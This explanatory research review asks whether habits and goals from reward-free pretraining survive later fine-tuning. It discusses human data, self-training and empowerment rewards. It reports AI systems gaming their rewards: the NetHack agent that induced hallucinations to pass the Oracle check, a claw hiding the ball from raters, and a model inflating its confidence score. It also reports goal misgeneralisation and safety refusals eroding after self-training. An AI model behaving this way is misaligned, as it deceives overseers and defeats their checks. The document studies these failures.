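Fine-tuning can change more than a search among codes can, but it has a systematic reason to change only what its reward measures. Suppose a cheetah rolls with probability p and runs upright with probability 1 − p, and the two earn task rewards r₁ and r₂. Its expected reward and the slope that training follows are

J = p·r₁ + (1 − p)·r₂ and dJ/dp = r₁ − r₂

Suppose the task rewards only speed, and a simulated cheetah is equally fast whether it rolls or uses its other movement. Its expected reward then doesn't depend on p, the probability that it rolls. If it rolled 70% of the time after pretraining, it has no incentive to roll less, although p may drift by chance. If the task subtracts 2 points for each roll, the slope of expected reward with respect to p becomes −2, and training reduces rolling.

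Reinforcement learning may favour old habits in such cases. *RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) found that, among the many policies that solve a new task, reinforcement learning tends to settle on those closest to the original policy, while fine-tuning on worked examples can end far from it. *Retaining by Doing* (2025) also found that language models forgot less under reinforcement learning. Both papers treat this as an advantage because the models keep their earlier abilities. But the same tendency would preserve rolling wherever rolling solves the new task. This is a prediction, because neither paper tested agents pretrained on novelty or skill discovery.

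Human feedback can catch faults that a formula misses, as it did with the one-legged walker, but people can judge only what the clips show. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* describes an agent trained with human feedback to grasp a ball with a claw. It learned to hold the claw between the ball and the camera, and people rewarded it because it looked like it was grasping the ball.

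### An exploit in NetHack

When the later reward has a loophole, an agent with better abilities is more likely to find it. The best-known example is *Motif*, which used the language model Llama 2 to compare pairs of the short messages that NetHack displays, such as "The door opens." A reward network was then trained on Llama 2's choices. An agent that learned from this intrinsic reward alone got a higher game score than one trained on the score itself. It also stayed alive longer and killed more monsters. Combining the two rewards raised the score further.

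The researchers then combined the intrinsic reward with a task reward of 50 points for finding the Oracle, a character deep in the dungeon. Earlier methods had made no meaningful progress on this task without human demonstrations, but this agent succeeded in about 30% of games. Yet it almost never left the first level. It survived for thousands of turns until it met a yellow mold, killed it and ate the corpse, which causes hallucinations that make monsters look like other characters. The agent then stayed near a monster without attacking until the monster looked like the Oracle. The game's success check tested only which character appeared next to the agent, so the agent received the points.

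The researchers call this "misalignment by composition", meaning that two rewards that each produce aligned behaviour alone produce misaligned behaviour together. But there is little evidence that the task reward produces aligned behaviour alone, because an agent trained only on it made no useful progress and so had no real chance to exploit the faulty check. The task reward was flawed from the start, and the intrinsic reward gave the agent the skill to exploit the flaw. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) similarly describes the episode as a familiar kind of reward hacking by a much more competent agent.

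It helped to correct the check so that success counted only if the agent was not hallucinating. Agents still performed well, though they succeeded less often. Rewording the prompt while keeping nearly the same meaning also helped. Llama 2's preferences then led to an agent that went down into the dungeon to look for the Oracle. It is reassuring that such a small change was enough, but worrying that nobody could have predicted from the wording which prompt would lead to the exploit.

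The agent optimised both rewards at once, so the experiment did not test whether fine-tuning can correct an agent after pretraining. Later evidence on *Motif* mostly concerns performance. In *Online Intrinsic Rewards for Decision Making Agents from Large Language Model Feedback*, Zheng, Henaff and colleagues (2024) matched *Motif*'s results on several NetHack tasks with a reward that the system learned during play. The two teams share two members, and matching the performance does not independently confirm misalignment by composition. *AI Finds A Way* retells the Oracle episode but does not repeat the experiment.

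### How much of pretraining survives

Whether a habit needs correcting also depends on how much of the pretrained agent is left after fine-tuning. Early results were discouraging for the whole approach. In URLB, the best methods reached 40–70% of full performance. Laskin and colleagues also ran 18 experiments on the length of pretraining, covering three families of intrinsic reward, three bodies and two kinds of input. In 9 of them, longer pretraining did not help or made the result worse. Agents that started from random weights did about as well as most pretrained ones when the input was body-sensor readings. Laskin and colleagues suspected that better fine-tuning methods would solve part of the problem.

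These results are from 2021. In 2026, Keller and colleagues got more favourable results with agents that learned the task policy from scratch. Starting the policy afresh is also a simple way to discard bad movement habits while keeping knowledge of how the world works.

Recent work suggests why carrying over more of the agent can hinder later learning. *Policy Plasticity Matters in Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found that as a network trains on a fixed set of recordings, the fraction of its units that stay active keeps falling even after performance levels off. Policies with 1 or 2 million steps of this training barely improved when they later practised in the environment. *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune* (2025) reports a similar problem in language models after long pretraining. *Do You Really Need to Pretrain Q-Functions for Online RL Fine-Tuning?*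 (2026) found that keeping the network that estimates future reward gave little or no lasting benefit and sometimes slowed learning. URLB also keeps this network, but there it has learned to predict intrinsic reward, so it is an even less suitable starting point for a task. Liu and Abbeel raised a related concern earlier in *Behavior From the Void*, suggesting that the parts of the agent that control behaviour be reset if the intrinsic and task rewards differ greatly in scale.

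Later training can also erase good behaviour. Wołczyk, Cupiał and colleagues (2024), in *Fine-tuning Reinforcement Learning Models is Secretly a Forgetting Mitigation Problem*, gave a simulated robot arm four jobs to do in order: hammer in a nail, push an object, pull out a peg and push an object around a wall. The pretrained arm could already do the last two, but it quickly lost the ability to do them while learning the first two, and it ended up doing no better than an arm trained from scratch. When the researchers also penalised the arm for departing from its pretrained behaviour in situations from its pretraining, it completed all four jobs 80% of the time. The pretraining in these experiments used task rewards or imitation.

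The penalty preserves whatever the agent used to do in those situations, whether or not anyone wants it. For example, it would preserve a robot's habit of throwing cups as well as a habit of putting them down gently. Designers who use such a method have to know what the agent's habits are to decide which ones to protect.

These losses are compatible with the finding that reinforcement learning causes relatively little forgetting, because a method can cause less forgetting than another and still cause a lot. *Endogenous Forgetting in RL Post-Training* (2026) shows that language models can lose abilities during reinforcement learning even when the set of training problems stays the same, and that replaying past successes reduces this forgetting. A habit that the new task does not require may therefore fade through interference or survive because nothing discourages it, and the task reward does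 not determine which happens.

An agent may retain a habit it no longer shows. Luo, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models*, trained small language models on an artificial grammar and then fine-tuned them on examples that left out some of its rules. The models soon changed how they generated text under the missing rules, but their internal representations of those rules stayed intact for much longer. *Fine Until Fine-Tuned Further* (2026) cites work in which seemingly erased knowledge came back after brief fine-tuning on loosely related data. If robots behave similarly, a cheetah that has stopped rolling might start again after training on some unrelated task, and a test before that training would not reveal the risk.

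### Whether an old goal can survive

A habit that survives later training may be only a clumsy movement, but it could also be a goal that the agent pursues skilfully. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* illustrates this second case, called goal misgeneralisation, with agents rewarded for opening boxes, each of which required a key. During training there were more boxes than keys, so it made sense to collect every key. When the researchers provided more keys than boxes, the agents kept collecting keys long after they had enough.

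An agent can keep pursuing an unintended goal even when it can observe that it is doing badly. In *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), an agent had to visit coloured spheres in the right order and could follow an expert that did so. When the researchers then replaced the expert with one that always chose a wrong order, the agent still followed it, although its observations included the negative rewards.

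Brown and Young (2026) ran the experiment closest to the question of leftover goals in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*. They trained agents for 3 million steps to reach one kind of object in a maze, such as a blue ring, and then trained most of them for another 3 million steps to reach a different kind. Afterwards they placed pairs of objects in new mazes and recorded which one each of 108 agents went to. The choices were consistent enough that a single score per object predicted the more popular object in about 90% of held-out pairs. Preferences from the first stage persisted after the second, even for colours and shapes that played no part in the second goal.

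Brown and Young explain this with a model in which an agent gives each colour and shape a value, and an object's value is the sum of the two. In a simplified version, where all features are equally easy to learn, each stage of training changes the values w as follows:

w_new = w + [(V − φᵀw) / ‖φ‖²] φ

The list φ has a 1 for each feature of the current goal and a 0 for every other feature, and V is the value that the goal reaches by the end of training. If V is 4 and all features start with a value of zero, training on blue rings gives "blue" and "ring" a value of 2 each. Training on red crosses then gives "red" and "cross" a value of 2 each, but doesn't change the values of "blue" and "ring", because φ is 0 for those features. The agent now values a blue ring as much as a red cross, though its latest training was only on red crosses.

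If the two goals share a colour, the agent may even keep preferring the old one. Training on red rings gives "red" and "ring" a value of 2 each. A red cross therefore starts the second stage at 2, and training splits the remaining 2 points between its features, leaving "red" at 3, "cross" at 1 and "ring" still at 2. Given a choice between a blue ring and a blue cross, the model predicts that the agent will pick the ring about 73% of the time. Brown and Young also found that a feature shared by both goals kept the agents from valuing the new feature as highly.

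Their agents were small, and they trained only one agent per sequence of goals. A version of the model that ignored the order of training predicted the agents' choices almost as well. Above all, both training stages had a task reward. None of these experiments shows goal misgeneralisation arising from reward-free pretraining.

The common worry that agents will keep seeking novelty after pretraining is unlikely to apply to agents like those in URLB, because their policies have no memory of past visits. Such agents could still be drawn to particular objects or places that used to be rewarding.

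### When correction works, and how to test it

Later training is most likely to correct an unwanted behaviour when the agent shows it during that training, the reward reflects it or a teacher notices it, and the agent can find a better alternative. The choice of training situations therefore matters as much as the reward. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) compared training in random environments with training in environments selected because the agent fell far short of the best possible result there. The selected environments made agents more robust against learning the wrong goal, though not in every case. Such a method should find situations in which an old goal conflicts with the new task. Even so, later training cannot undo damage the agent did during pretraining, such as a robot breaking a vase.

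A version of Brown and Young's experiment without extrinsic reward in pretraining would come closest to showing whether pretrained goals persist. In the first stage, curiosity would be the agents' only reward, and the mazes would contain rings that flicker at random whenever an agent comes near. The flicker should attract the agents, as the noisy television did. In the second stage, the agents would earn a reward for reaching red crosses in mazes without rings. The researchers would then put both objects in new mazes and see where the agents went.

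One comparison group would skip the first stage. Another would encounter rings during the second stage as worthless decoys, with each detour reducing reward. All groups would have to be equally good at reaching a cross when it appears alone. The researchers should also vary the length of the first stage, repeat each condition with many random starting points, and test again after training on an unrelated task.

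If pretrained agents chose rings no more often than agents without pretraining, even after long pretraining, the case for later correction would be much stronger. If only the agents that had met decoys ignored the rings, later training would correct only the habits that trainers had thought to provoke. If even those agents went back to the rings after unrelated training, the correction would have hidden the old goal without removing it.

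## Whether data from human behaviour can take the place of a reward

An agent that has only explored has seen no examples of how people do things, and this may matter more than the lack of a task reward. On this view, an agent that learns from records of people will move, write or act roughly as they do, even if nobody scores it on a task, whereas one that learns only from its own exploration has no reason to. An agent might also learn from these records what people want but don't write down. For example, someone who carries a glass of water across a room holds it upright and walks around the vase, although nobody asked for either.

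Researchers have tried adding human recordings to a robot's reward-free training, and they have tried training a language model mostly on its own output after it has learned from human text. If the claim is right, the robot should behave more like a person, and the language model should lose some of what it learned from the human text.

### Human movement as a guide

In *Zero-Shot Whole-Body Humanoid Control via Behavioral Foundation Models*, Tirinzoni, Touati and colleagues (2025) trained a simulated humanoid called Meta Motivo using about 29 hours of motion capture, which records the positions of people's bodies as they move. The 8,902 recordings show people running, dancing, throwing and doing everyday things around the house. They include no labels or motor commands, so the agent has to learn by trial and error how to produce such movements.

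The reward-free part of the training belongs to the same family as the agents that Sikchi and colleagues adapted by searching among skill codes. For each code z, the agent learns a policy, along with two networks, F and B, that together predict where the policy will lead:

M(s′ | s, a, z) ≈ F(s, a, z)ᵀB(s′) · ρ(s′)

M is how often the agent will be in state s′, with later visits counting for less, if it takes action a in state s and then follows the policy for z. ρ(s′) is how common that state is in the training data. As with those agents, the program turns a user's task reward r into a code without further training. It does this by averaging r(s)B(s) over stored states.

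This method gives the agent little reason to learn one way of moving rather than another. On a simple two-legged walker it tended to produce only a few policies, which did badly on the tasks people cared about. Tirinzoni and colleagues therefore added a discriminator. The program gives each recording a code of its own, the average of B(s) over the states in it. The discriminator takes a state and a code and estimates the probability D that the state comes from the matching recording and not from the agent's own behaviour under that code. The agent then earns a second reward:

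log [D / (1 − D)]

This is zero when the discriminator cannot tell the agent from a person, about 2.2 when D is 0.9, and about −2.2 when D is 0.1. The recordings thus influence the agent through a reward for resembling people, which is unrelated to any task.

The researchers tested Meta Motivo on 45 task rewards, such as moving forward or jumping, and on 50 poses. They compared it with TD3, a standard learning algorithm, which they trained from scratch on each task. Meta Motivo earned on average 61% of TD3's score on the task rewards. Fifty people compared video clips of the two. For the reward tasks, they judged that both performed the requested behaviour about equally often, but they found Meta Motivo more human-like in 83% of cases and TD3 in 4%. For the poses, those figures were 69% and 6%, although TD3 reached 98% of the poses and Meta Motivo 48%.

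This is good evidence that human data can supply what a task reward leaves out. A reward for moving forward does not specify what the arms should do. TD3 moves them in whatever way earns more reward, while Meta Motivo moves them more as a person would. But TD3 learned from a task reward, and the raters never saw an agent that had learned from exploration alone, so the 83% does not measure how much more human-like Meta Motivo is than that kind of agent.

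Two further tests show that access to human-like experience is not enough on its own. When the researchers removed the reward-free term and left only the imitation reward, the agent got worse both at new tasks and at following recorded movements. They also trained a new agent on a record of all 30 million steps Meta Motivo took during training, without letting it act for itself. The new agent did much worse, even though its data came from an agent that moved like a person. Learning from a fixed record is hard for technical reasons, which may explain much of the difference.

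The agent also cannot learn to avoid a vase from Meta Motivo's recordings. The researchers removed those in which people interacted with objects, and the agent senses only its own body. In such data, a person stepping around a vase looks the same as a person making the same movement with nothing there. The agent can learn from these recordings to walk like a person, but it cannot learn why people choose the paths they do.

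### A real humanoid

*BFM-Zero* (Li, Luo and colleagues, 2025), a successor to Meta Motivo by several of the same developers, applied the method to the Unitree G1, a physical humanoid robot with 29 joints. The team used only 40 recordings, about 2.4 hours in total. The agent practised in simulation for about 192 million steps and then controlled the robot without further training. The robot danced, took up poses and followed simple task rewards, including a combined one for walking backwards with its arms raised. After people kicked it, pushed it and dragged it to the ground, it recovered its balance or stood up again in a way the team describes as natural. Most of this evidence comes from demonstrations of selected tasks.

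Human data did not cover everything the designers wanted, so they added six hand-written penalties for pushing joints to their limits, abrupt changes of action, contact between parts of the body, tilted feet, rolling ankles and slipping. The penalty for joint limits had the largest weight, 100 times that for abrupt changes, partly because reaching a limit can damage the hardware. Recordings of people do not show how far a G1's joints can safely turn. The training was therefore not strictly reward-free, since the designers used an ordinary penalty to protect the robot from damage, a concern Laskin and colleagues had raised.

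Li and colleagues also compared human data with the agent's own experience. To turn a task reward into a code, the program averages over a sample of states. States from the human recordings led to better policies for walking forwards, backwards and sideways, which the recordings cover well, while states the agent had generated itself led to better policies for turning on the spot, crouching and walking low. Human data did better on average, but this may be partly because the simulator randomly varied the robot's physics while the agent was collecting its own data. Exploration seems to add something to imitation for tasks that people seldom perform in recordings.

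### What imitation copies

People do many things that nobody would want a machine to repeat. The G1 robot can reproduce fighting movements because the people in its source videos and recordings fought as well as walked and danced. A user who wants a household assistant does not need this skill.

Language models show the problem more exactly. In pretraining, a model learns to predict the next token, a word or part of a word, in a huge body of mostly human text. If p(x) is how often each continuation x occurs in the text and q(x) is the probability the model gives it, training minimises

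−Σ p(x) log₂ q(x)

The average loss is smallest when the model's predicted distribution, q, equals the distribution in the data, p. Suppose that in 5% of stories about an angry cook, the next thing the cook does is slam a cupboard. A model that predicts slamming 5% of the time has an average loss of 0.29 bits. If it predicts slamming only 1% of the time, its loss rises to 0.35 bits, and if it gives slamming a probability of zero, its loss is infinite. The objective therefore penalises a model for behaving better than the people in its data.

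Even so, human data is a better starting point than skill discovery. In Eysenbach and colleagues' grid worlds, an ideal skill-discovery agent visits unwanted cells as often as any others. A perfect imitator breaks vases only as often as the people in its data do, which is seldom if the data are a fair sample of daily life. Text is not a fair sample, though, because people are more likely to write about a vase that broke than one that didn't.

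### What models learn from reading about AI

Writing about AI may be lopsided in the same way, since stories about machines that turn on their makers are more exciting than stories about obedient ones. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested whether such text affects how a model acts. They pretrained language models with 6.9 billion parameters (adjustable numbers) on about 550 billion tokens and varied only the text about AI. One model read ordinary web text. A second read web text with most discussion of AI filtered out. The other two read the ordinary text plus synthetic documents, about 1% of the total, about AI systems in high-stakes situations. The AI systems behaved badly in one model's documents and well in the other's.

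The models then answered 4,174 questions, each with one aligned and one misaligned option. In one, an AI that is designing its successor can make it loyal to the developers' goals, or make it loyal to the AI's own goals and hide this from evaluators. The synthetic documents covered situations from some of the questions but not others. The models chose the misaligned option this often:

| Pretraining text | Questions the documents covered | Other questions |
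|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about badly behaved AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% |

The model trained on ordinary text chose the misaligned option more often than the model trained on little text about AI, so human writing about AI made the model's choices worse. Its overall rate was 51%, but choosing at random between two options would give 50%, so this rate does not show that the model had come to favour misbehaviour. The drop to 9% takes the rate far below chance and extends to questions that none of the documents covered.

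Other AI models wrote the most effective text to specification, so it was not a record of human behaviour. The stories often included an explanation of why the AI character rejected the harmful option. People expressed their wishes by deciding what the stories should show. This resembles guided skill discovery more than imitation, and it suggests that selecting the data matters more than whether a person produced it.

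Tice and colleagues then gave all four models the same further training on conversations and preferences, including examples of safe behaviour. When instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model pretrained on ordinary text still chose the misaligned option 34% of the time, compared with 9% for the model that had read about well-behaved AI. This supports the view that pretraining leaves traces that later training does not remove. But the model that had read about badly behaved AI also ended up better aligned than the ordinary one, possibly because having seen the behaviour made it easier to train away. Another complication is that adding the good examples only in the last 1% of pretraining worked almost as well as including them throughout, with 15% misaligned choices after the further training against 13%.

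The researchers had the resources for only one training run per condition, and they tested models on choosing between two written options, which is much easier than acting well over a long task. The good examples also did not prevent the known problem of models misbehaving more broadly after fine-tuning on a narrow set of unsafe examples.

### Models that set their own problems

Other researchers have tried to do without human data after pretraining. In *Absolute Zero*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025) had a language model write short programming problems and then solve them. Each problem involves a program, an input and an output. The model works out one of these from the other two, or writes a program that fits several examples of inputs and outputs. A code executor checks the answer by running the program.

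The model earns 1 for a correct answer. For writing a problem, it earns

r = 0 if it solves the problem never or always, and otherwise 1 − (its success rate)

If the model solves a problem in two of eight attempts, for example, it receives a reward of 0.75 for writing that problem. If it succeeds seven times, it receives 0.125. This is close to rewarding an agent for learning progress, because a problem that is already easy or still impossible teaches the model little. The formula gives the highest reward for the hardest problems that the model can sometimes solve, although Zhao and colleagues describe it as favouring moderate difficulty.

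With this training, the average score of a 7-billion-parameter model specialised in code rose from 56.6 to 61.6 on programming tests and from 23.9 to 39.1 on mathematics tests. Overall, it averaged 1.8 points more than the best earlier model of that size, which had trained on 57,000 curated problems.

Absolute Zero is not strictly reward-free, since the code executor supplies an outside check of correctness. People also chose Python as the environment to explore and barred programs from using certain packages that might harm the system. Most importantly, "zero data" describes only the later stage of training. The model could already write programs because it had been trained on a large amount of human text. An agent that starts from random weights lacks that training, so Absolute Zero's success is weak evidence that exploration alone would lead to useful behaviour.

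The researchers also noticed that a version based on Llama 3.1, a model from Meta, occasionally produced worrying reasoning. They call this an "uh-oh moment" and recommend research on safer training. These examples do not show that the self-training caused the problem, because the original Llama might have produced similar text.

### Confidence as the only reward

Intuitor comes closer to reward-free learning. Zhao, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason without External Rewards*, gave a model 7,500 mathematics problems without their answers and rewarded it for its own confidence. For each token it writes, the model gives every token in its vocabulary V a probability. The reward is the average, over all the tokens in an answer, of

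−(1/|V|) Σ log(|V| · p(j))

where the sum runs over the vocabulary and p(j) is the probability of token j. With a vocabulary of only two tokens, the score is 0 if both are equally likely and about 0.51 if the probabilities are 0.9 and 0.1. The model writes seven answers to each problem, and training makes those with above-average confidence more likely.

A 3-billion-parameter model trained in this way improved from 54.4% to 61.2% on a mathematics test, compared with 63.6% when trained on the correct answers. On a programming test that neither version had trained for, the model rewarded for confidence rose from 9.3% to 15.3%, while the one trained on correct answers fell slightly, to 8.5%. An intrinsic reward can thus move a model towards what people want without anyone checking its work.

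Here too, the model had help from people. They wrote the problems, and human text shaped the original model. Human text also restrained the model during training, through a penalty for moving too far from the original model's way of writing. Laidlaw and colleagues propose a similar penalty for agents that optimise an imperfect reward.

Such a reward can fail easily, as the researchers found when they used a fixed copy of the original model to measure confidence. After about 100 updates, the model being trained learned to add a second, already solved problem to its answer, which raised its confidence score while its accuracy collapsed. This did not happen when the confidence measure changed along with the model. However, that result does not rule out that a model could become steadily more confident in its own mistakes over much longer training.

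The fixed-copy result applies fairly directly to exploring agents, because any agent that can raise its intrinsic reward without doing anything useful may learn to do so. The gains in accuracy are less relevant to such agents, since confidence is informative only in a model that already knows a good deal.

### Safety after self-training

Better scores on mathematics and programming do not show that a model still behaves as people intend. In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) sent harmful requests to four Absolute Zero models and to the same models before self-training. All four gave fewer safe responses after self-training. The researchers also ran the training themselves on two models for 200 steps, testing every 10 steps, and found that safety declined gradually, even though the problems the models set themselves contained nothing openly harmful.

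The same study tested SEAgent, which operates a computer and sets itself harder tasks as it improves. Of these systems, it is the most like an exploring agent, because it learns by acting in an environment. Before self-training it refused harmful instructions and avoided phishing websites, but afterwards it carried out such instructions and clicked on such sites.

The Absolute Zero models in this test were trained from base models, which have had no separate safety training, so they had relatively little caution to lose. *Safe Evolution with Circuit Anchors* (2026) covers the more important case of models that already refuse almost all harmful requests. It followed three such models, from the Qwen, Gemma and Llama families, through 500 steps of self-training with Absolute Zero and another method. Their refusal rates fell from 96–99% to about 70–75%, mostly in the first 200 steps.

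These results fit the claim that the models got their good behaviour from human data and gradually lose it when trained without such data, but they do not establish that self-generated data causes the loss. *SEABench* (2026) objects that Shao and colleagues compared models before and after self-training without tracing individual failures to it or ruling out chance. Chance is an unlikely explanation because three model families declined similarly, but fine-tuning of any kind might have caused the declines. Shao and colleagues cite work by Xiangyu Qi and others which found that fine-tuning on data people have chosen can also weaken safety, even when nobody intends it. To settle the matter, researchers would have to train copies of the same model for equally long on human-written problems and see whether their safety declines less.

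A model can also behave differently without losing anything it learned. Shao and colleagues had a large coding model solve programming problems over three rounds and save notes on strategies that worked. Its weights did not change. The model refused 99.4% of requests for malicious code without the notes, but only 54.4% with them. Telling it to treat the notes as references and decide for itself raised refusals to 66.9%. The model evidently still had a tendency to refuse, but notes on how to complete tasks were enough to suppress it in many cases.

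Later safety training did not fully restore an Absolute Zero model's safety either. It raised the share of safe responses from 59.5% to 62.75%, still below the level before self-training. The researchers describe this safety training as lightweight, so more thorough training might do better.

These studies apply only to robots that have first learned from people, since a robot that starts from random weights has no habit of refusing that further training could remove. Researchers could test directly whether behaviour learned from people lasts by switching off Meta Motivo's discriminator, continuing the reward-free training and asking people at intervals how natural its movements look. If the movements stayed humanlike, recordings of people would be needed only at the start of training; otherwise they would be needed for as long as the agent kept learning.

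Self-training can also make a model safer. In *SIGMA* (2026), a model generates its own training dilemmas and marking criteria from a Model Spec, a written statement of how it should behave. Harmful behaviour fell from 79.1 to 3.8 on the Agentic Misalignment test and from 22.6 to 14.8 on AgentHarm. Both tests involve tasks with many steps, although the model had trained only on single exchanges. The results most likely differ from Absolute Zero's because *SIGMA*'s model practised decisions about harm instead of Python, but the models and tests differ too much to be sure. A curious robot cannot read a Model Spec, so its developers would need something like the foundation model in FoG to turn the text into scores for the robot's actions.

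## Whether an agent can be rewarded for widening people's options

Preference comparisons, recordings and written specifications give an agent information about what people want. Some researchers think an agent could be helpful without any of that information. They would reward the agent for the empowerment of the people around it rather than its own, using the measure that Klyubin and colleagues introduced.

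Suppose a person in a closed room can reach any of 4 cells within a few steps. The person's empowerment is log₂ 4, or 2 bits. If the agent opens the door, the person can reach 16 cells in the same number of steps, which raises their empowerment to 4 bits. The agent's reward for opening the door is this 2-bit increase, and it doesn't need to know where the person wants to go, or whether they want to leave.

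Such a reward can also discourage the agent from breaking a vase. Suppose the person can reach any of the 16 cells and, on the way, either leave the vase standing or knock it over. That makes 32 possible outcomes, or 5 bits. If the agent breaks the vase, only 16 outcomes remain, so the person loses 1 bit. Oddly, the vase counts only while the person could break it, so a vase the person cannot reach in time adds nothing.

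### Clearing the way in small worlds

Du, Tiomkin and colleagues (2020), in *AvE*, compared this kind of help with the usual approach, in which the helper guesses the person's goal. In their grid world, heavy blocks trapped a simulated person who was trying to reach a goal cell. The helper could move the blocks and see the person, but it could not see the goal. One helper's reward was the logarithm of the number of different arrangements of person and blocks that could follow. The others kept a list of candidate goals and updated the probability of each as the person moved. The researchers ran 100 trials per condition and counted a trial as a failure if the person had not arrived after 1,000 steps:

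| Helper | Success, person trapped in a corner | Success, person trapped in the centre | Average steps from the centre, when successful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guesses between two goals, one of them right | 100% | 100% | 2.57 |
| Guesses between two goals, both wrong | 92% | 55% | 3.3 |
| Treats every cell as a possible goal | 90% | 50% | 2.27 |
| Increases empowerment | 100% | 100% | 4.8 |

The guessing helpers failed when they pushed a block onto the true goal. The person then waited beside the block, which gave the helpers no further evidence, so nothing changed. The empowering helper didn't guess the goal, so it couldn't guess wrong, but it took almost twice as long as a helper with a short, correct list of possible goals. Du and colleagues conclude that guessing is better when the possible goals are few and known.

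Franzmeyer, Malinowski and Henriques (2021), in *Learning Altruistic Behaviours in Reinforcement Learning without External Rewards*, call an agent altruistic if it increases another agent's choice. They call the other agent the "leader" and measure its choice in three ways. The simplest is the number of states the leader can reach in n steps. The second is the entropy of the leader's state after n steps, which also accounts for how likely each state is. The third, immediate choice, is the entropy of the leader's next action.

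In one test, the leader could reach an apple only if the helper stood on a switch that held a door open. In another, the door was always open and the apple lay in a dead end. Helpers that looked far enough ahead held the door in the first test and kept out of the way in the second. Some short-sighted helpers stood at the entrance to the dead end and kept the leader from the apple, because a leader in a dead end has few places to go next.

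Franzmeyer and colleagues also ran the method from *AvE* on both tests, looking 1, 3 or 12 steps ahead. It opened the door only when looking 3 steps ahead, but at that setting it also blocked the dead end, so none of the three settings worked in both tests. They suspect that the method's approximation of empowerment mixes in the helper's own options.

Their larger experiments used immediate choice. In a foraging game, two agents had to stand on different sides of an apple to collect it. A helper rewarded for the leader's choice did about as well as one that shared the leader's reward for apples. In a game of tag, three helpers shielded the leader from pursuers, and the leader was caught less often when the helpers were rewarded for its choice than when they shared its reward. The researchers attribute this to more frequent feedback, since the leader's choice changed at every step, while the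 shared reward changed only when a pursuer caught the leader.

### From grids to people

Du and colleagues also tested their approach with 20 people who played Lunar Lander, a game in which the player fires thrusters to land a spacecraft between two flags. A copilot program that could not see the flags adjusted the player's controls. Players succeeded 17% of the time with a copilot trained only on a reward for landing in the right place, and 33% of the time when the copilot's reward also included a bonus for empowerment. Calculating empowerment exactly would have taken too long, so the bonus was the variance in where the craft ended up over ten random simulated flights.

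The copilot with the bonus steadied the craft, which made it easier to steer. But the copilot also had a task reward, so the experiment shows that empowerment can add to a task reward, not that it can replace one. When the researchers gave the bonus too much weight, the copilot tended to override the player and hover, because a craft in the air has more places it can go than one that has landed.

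Myers, Ellis and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards*, did without the task reward and looked for a measure that would work in more complicated settings. Their helper learns to predict the future twice, once with knowledge of what the person has just done and once without it. Its reward is the difference:

r = log P(s⁺ | s, a) − log P(s⁺ | s)

Here s is the current state, a is the person's action and s⁺ is a state some random number of steps later. If picking up an onion is followed by a pot of soup on the table with probability 0.8, and the average probability over everything the person might have done is 0.2, the reward is log₂(0.8/0.2), or 2 bits. The helper therefore tries to create situations in which the person's actions make a large difference. Myers and colleagues call the average of this reward effective empowerment. Like the measure Matusch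 and colleagues applied to game recordings, it includes only the influence people actually use.

In the grid world with two blocks, this method eventually did as well as *AvE*, though it learned more slowly. With five or more blocks, it did much better than *AvE*, which did worse than a helper that acted at random. The researchers also tried Overcooked, a game in which two cooks share a kitchen. No real people took part in either experiment, and the partner in Overcooked was a network trained to imitate human players. Across three kitchens, the researchers' helper scored 21% to 40% more than a random one, and it also beat a helper that tried to infer the partner's reward. In one kitchen, it waited for the partner to put an onion in an empty pot and then added another, although a second pot was nearly full.

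Myers and colleagues also prove a link between effective empowerment E and the reward J that people obtain on average over the goals they might have:

√E ≤ (β/e) · J

where β measures how reliably people choose good actions and e is about 2.72. If E becomes four times as large, the guaranteed minimum for J doubles. The proof requires the helper to look far ahead, and it assumes that people's possible goals are spread evenly over all states. People would have to be as likely to want a broken vase as an intact one. It also assumes that, given enough time, a person can reach any state, which is no longer true once something has broken for good. The theorem therefore leaves out two facts that matter for preventing damage, namely that people dislike most breakages and that many breakages are permanent.

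Ellis, Myers and colleagues (2025) applied the idea to language models in *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans*, where they trained assistants that suggest code as a programmer types. They observed that a programmer writing routine code has little influence on the result, because what comes next is easy to predict. An assistant should therefore write the predictable part and stop where the programmer has a decision to make.

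To create training examples, their program cuts a human-written file at a random point and uses a language model to estimate how likely each of the next tokens (pieces of text) is. It keeps the longest continuation for which −log₂ P stays below a threshold, where P is the probability of the whole continuation. Suppose the threshold is 1 bit, so P must be above 0.5, and the next four tokens have probabilities of 0.95, 0.9, 0.9 and 0.3. The first three together have a probability of 0.77, but adding the fourth lowers it to 0.23. The assistant therefore learns to suggest three tokens and leave the fourth to the programmer.

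In a study with 18 programmers, participants preferred this assistant to a strong baseline 78% of the time. They accepted its suggestions 31% more often and later deleted 26% less of the text they had accepted. With a simulated programmer, the assistants raised the success rate on difficult problems by an average of 192% over assistants that had only learned to imitate human code. These results are the best evidence that the approach, which requires no ratings from users, can help people with real work. They are weaker evidence for empowerment itself, because people may just like an assistant that makes fewer, safer suggestions. The method also depends on human-written programs and, like Absolute Zero, on a model that has already learned from human text.

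### Whether options can stand in for values

These experiments concern helpers with narrow jobs. *Empowerment is (almost) All We Need* (Cannell, 2022) makes a much larger claim about AI systems more capable than people. Cannell argues that health, wealth, knowledge and influence make nearly any long-term goal easier to achieve, so an AI that increases people's power helps them whatever their goals are, without needing a detailed model of human values. In his formal version, if a person cares nearly as much about the distant future as about the present, the plan that maximises their future power becomes almost the same as the plan that maximises what they truly value.

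Rewarding an AI for empowering people has an advantage over having it learn their values directly. People's values change, so a model of them becomes less accurate over time, and an AI that locked in today's values could do lasting harm. Empowering people leaves later generations free to decide for themselves. Cannell adds that much of what people enjoy, including status, curiosity and most games, already serves empowerment, with sex as the main exception.

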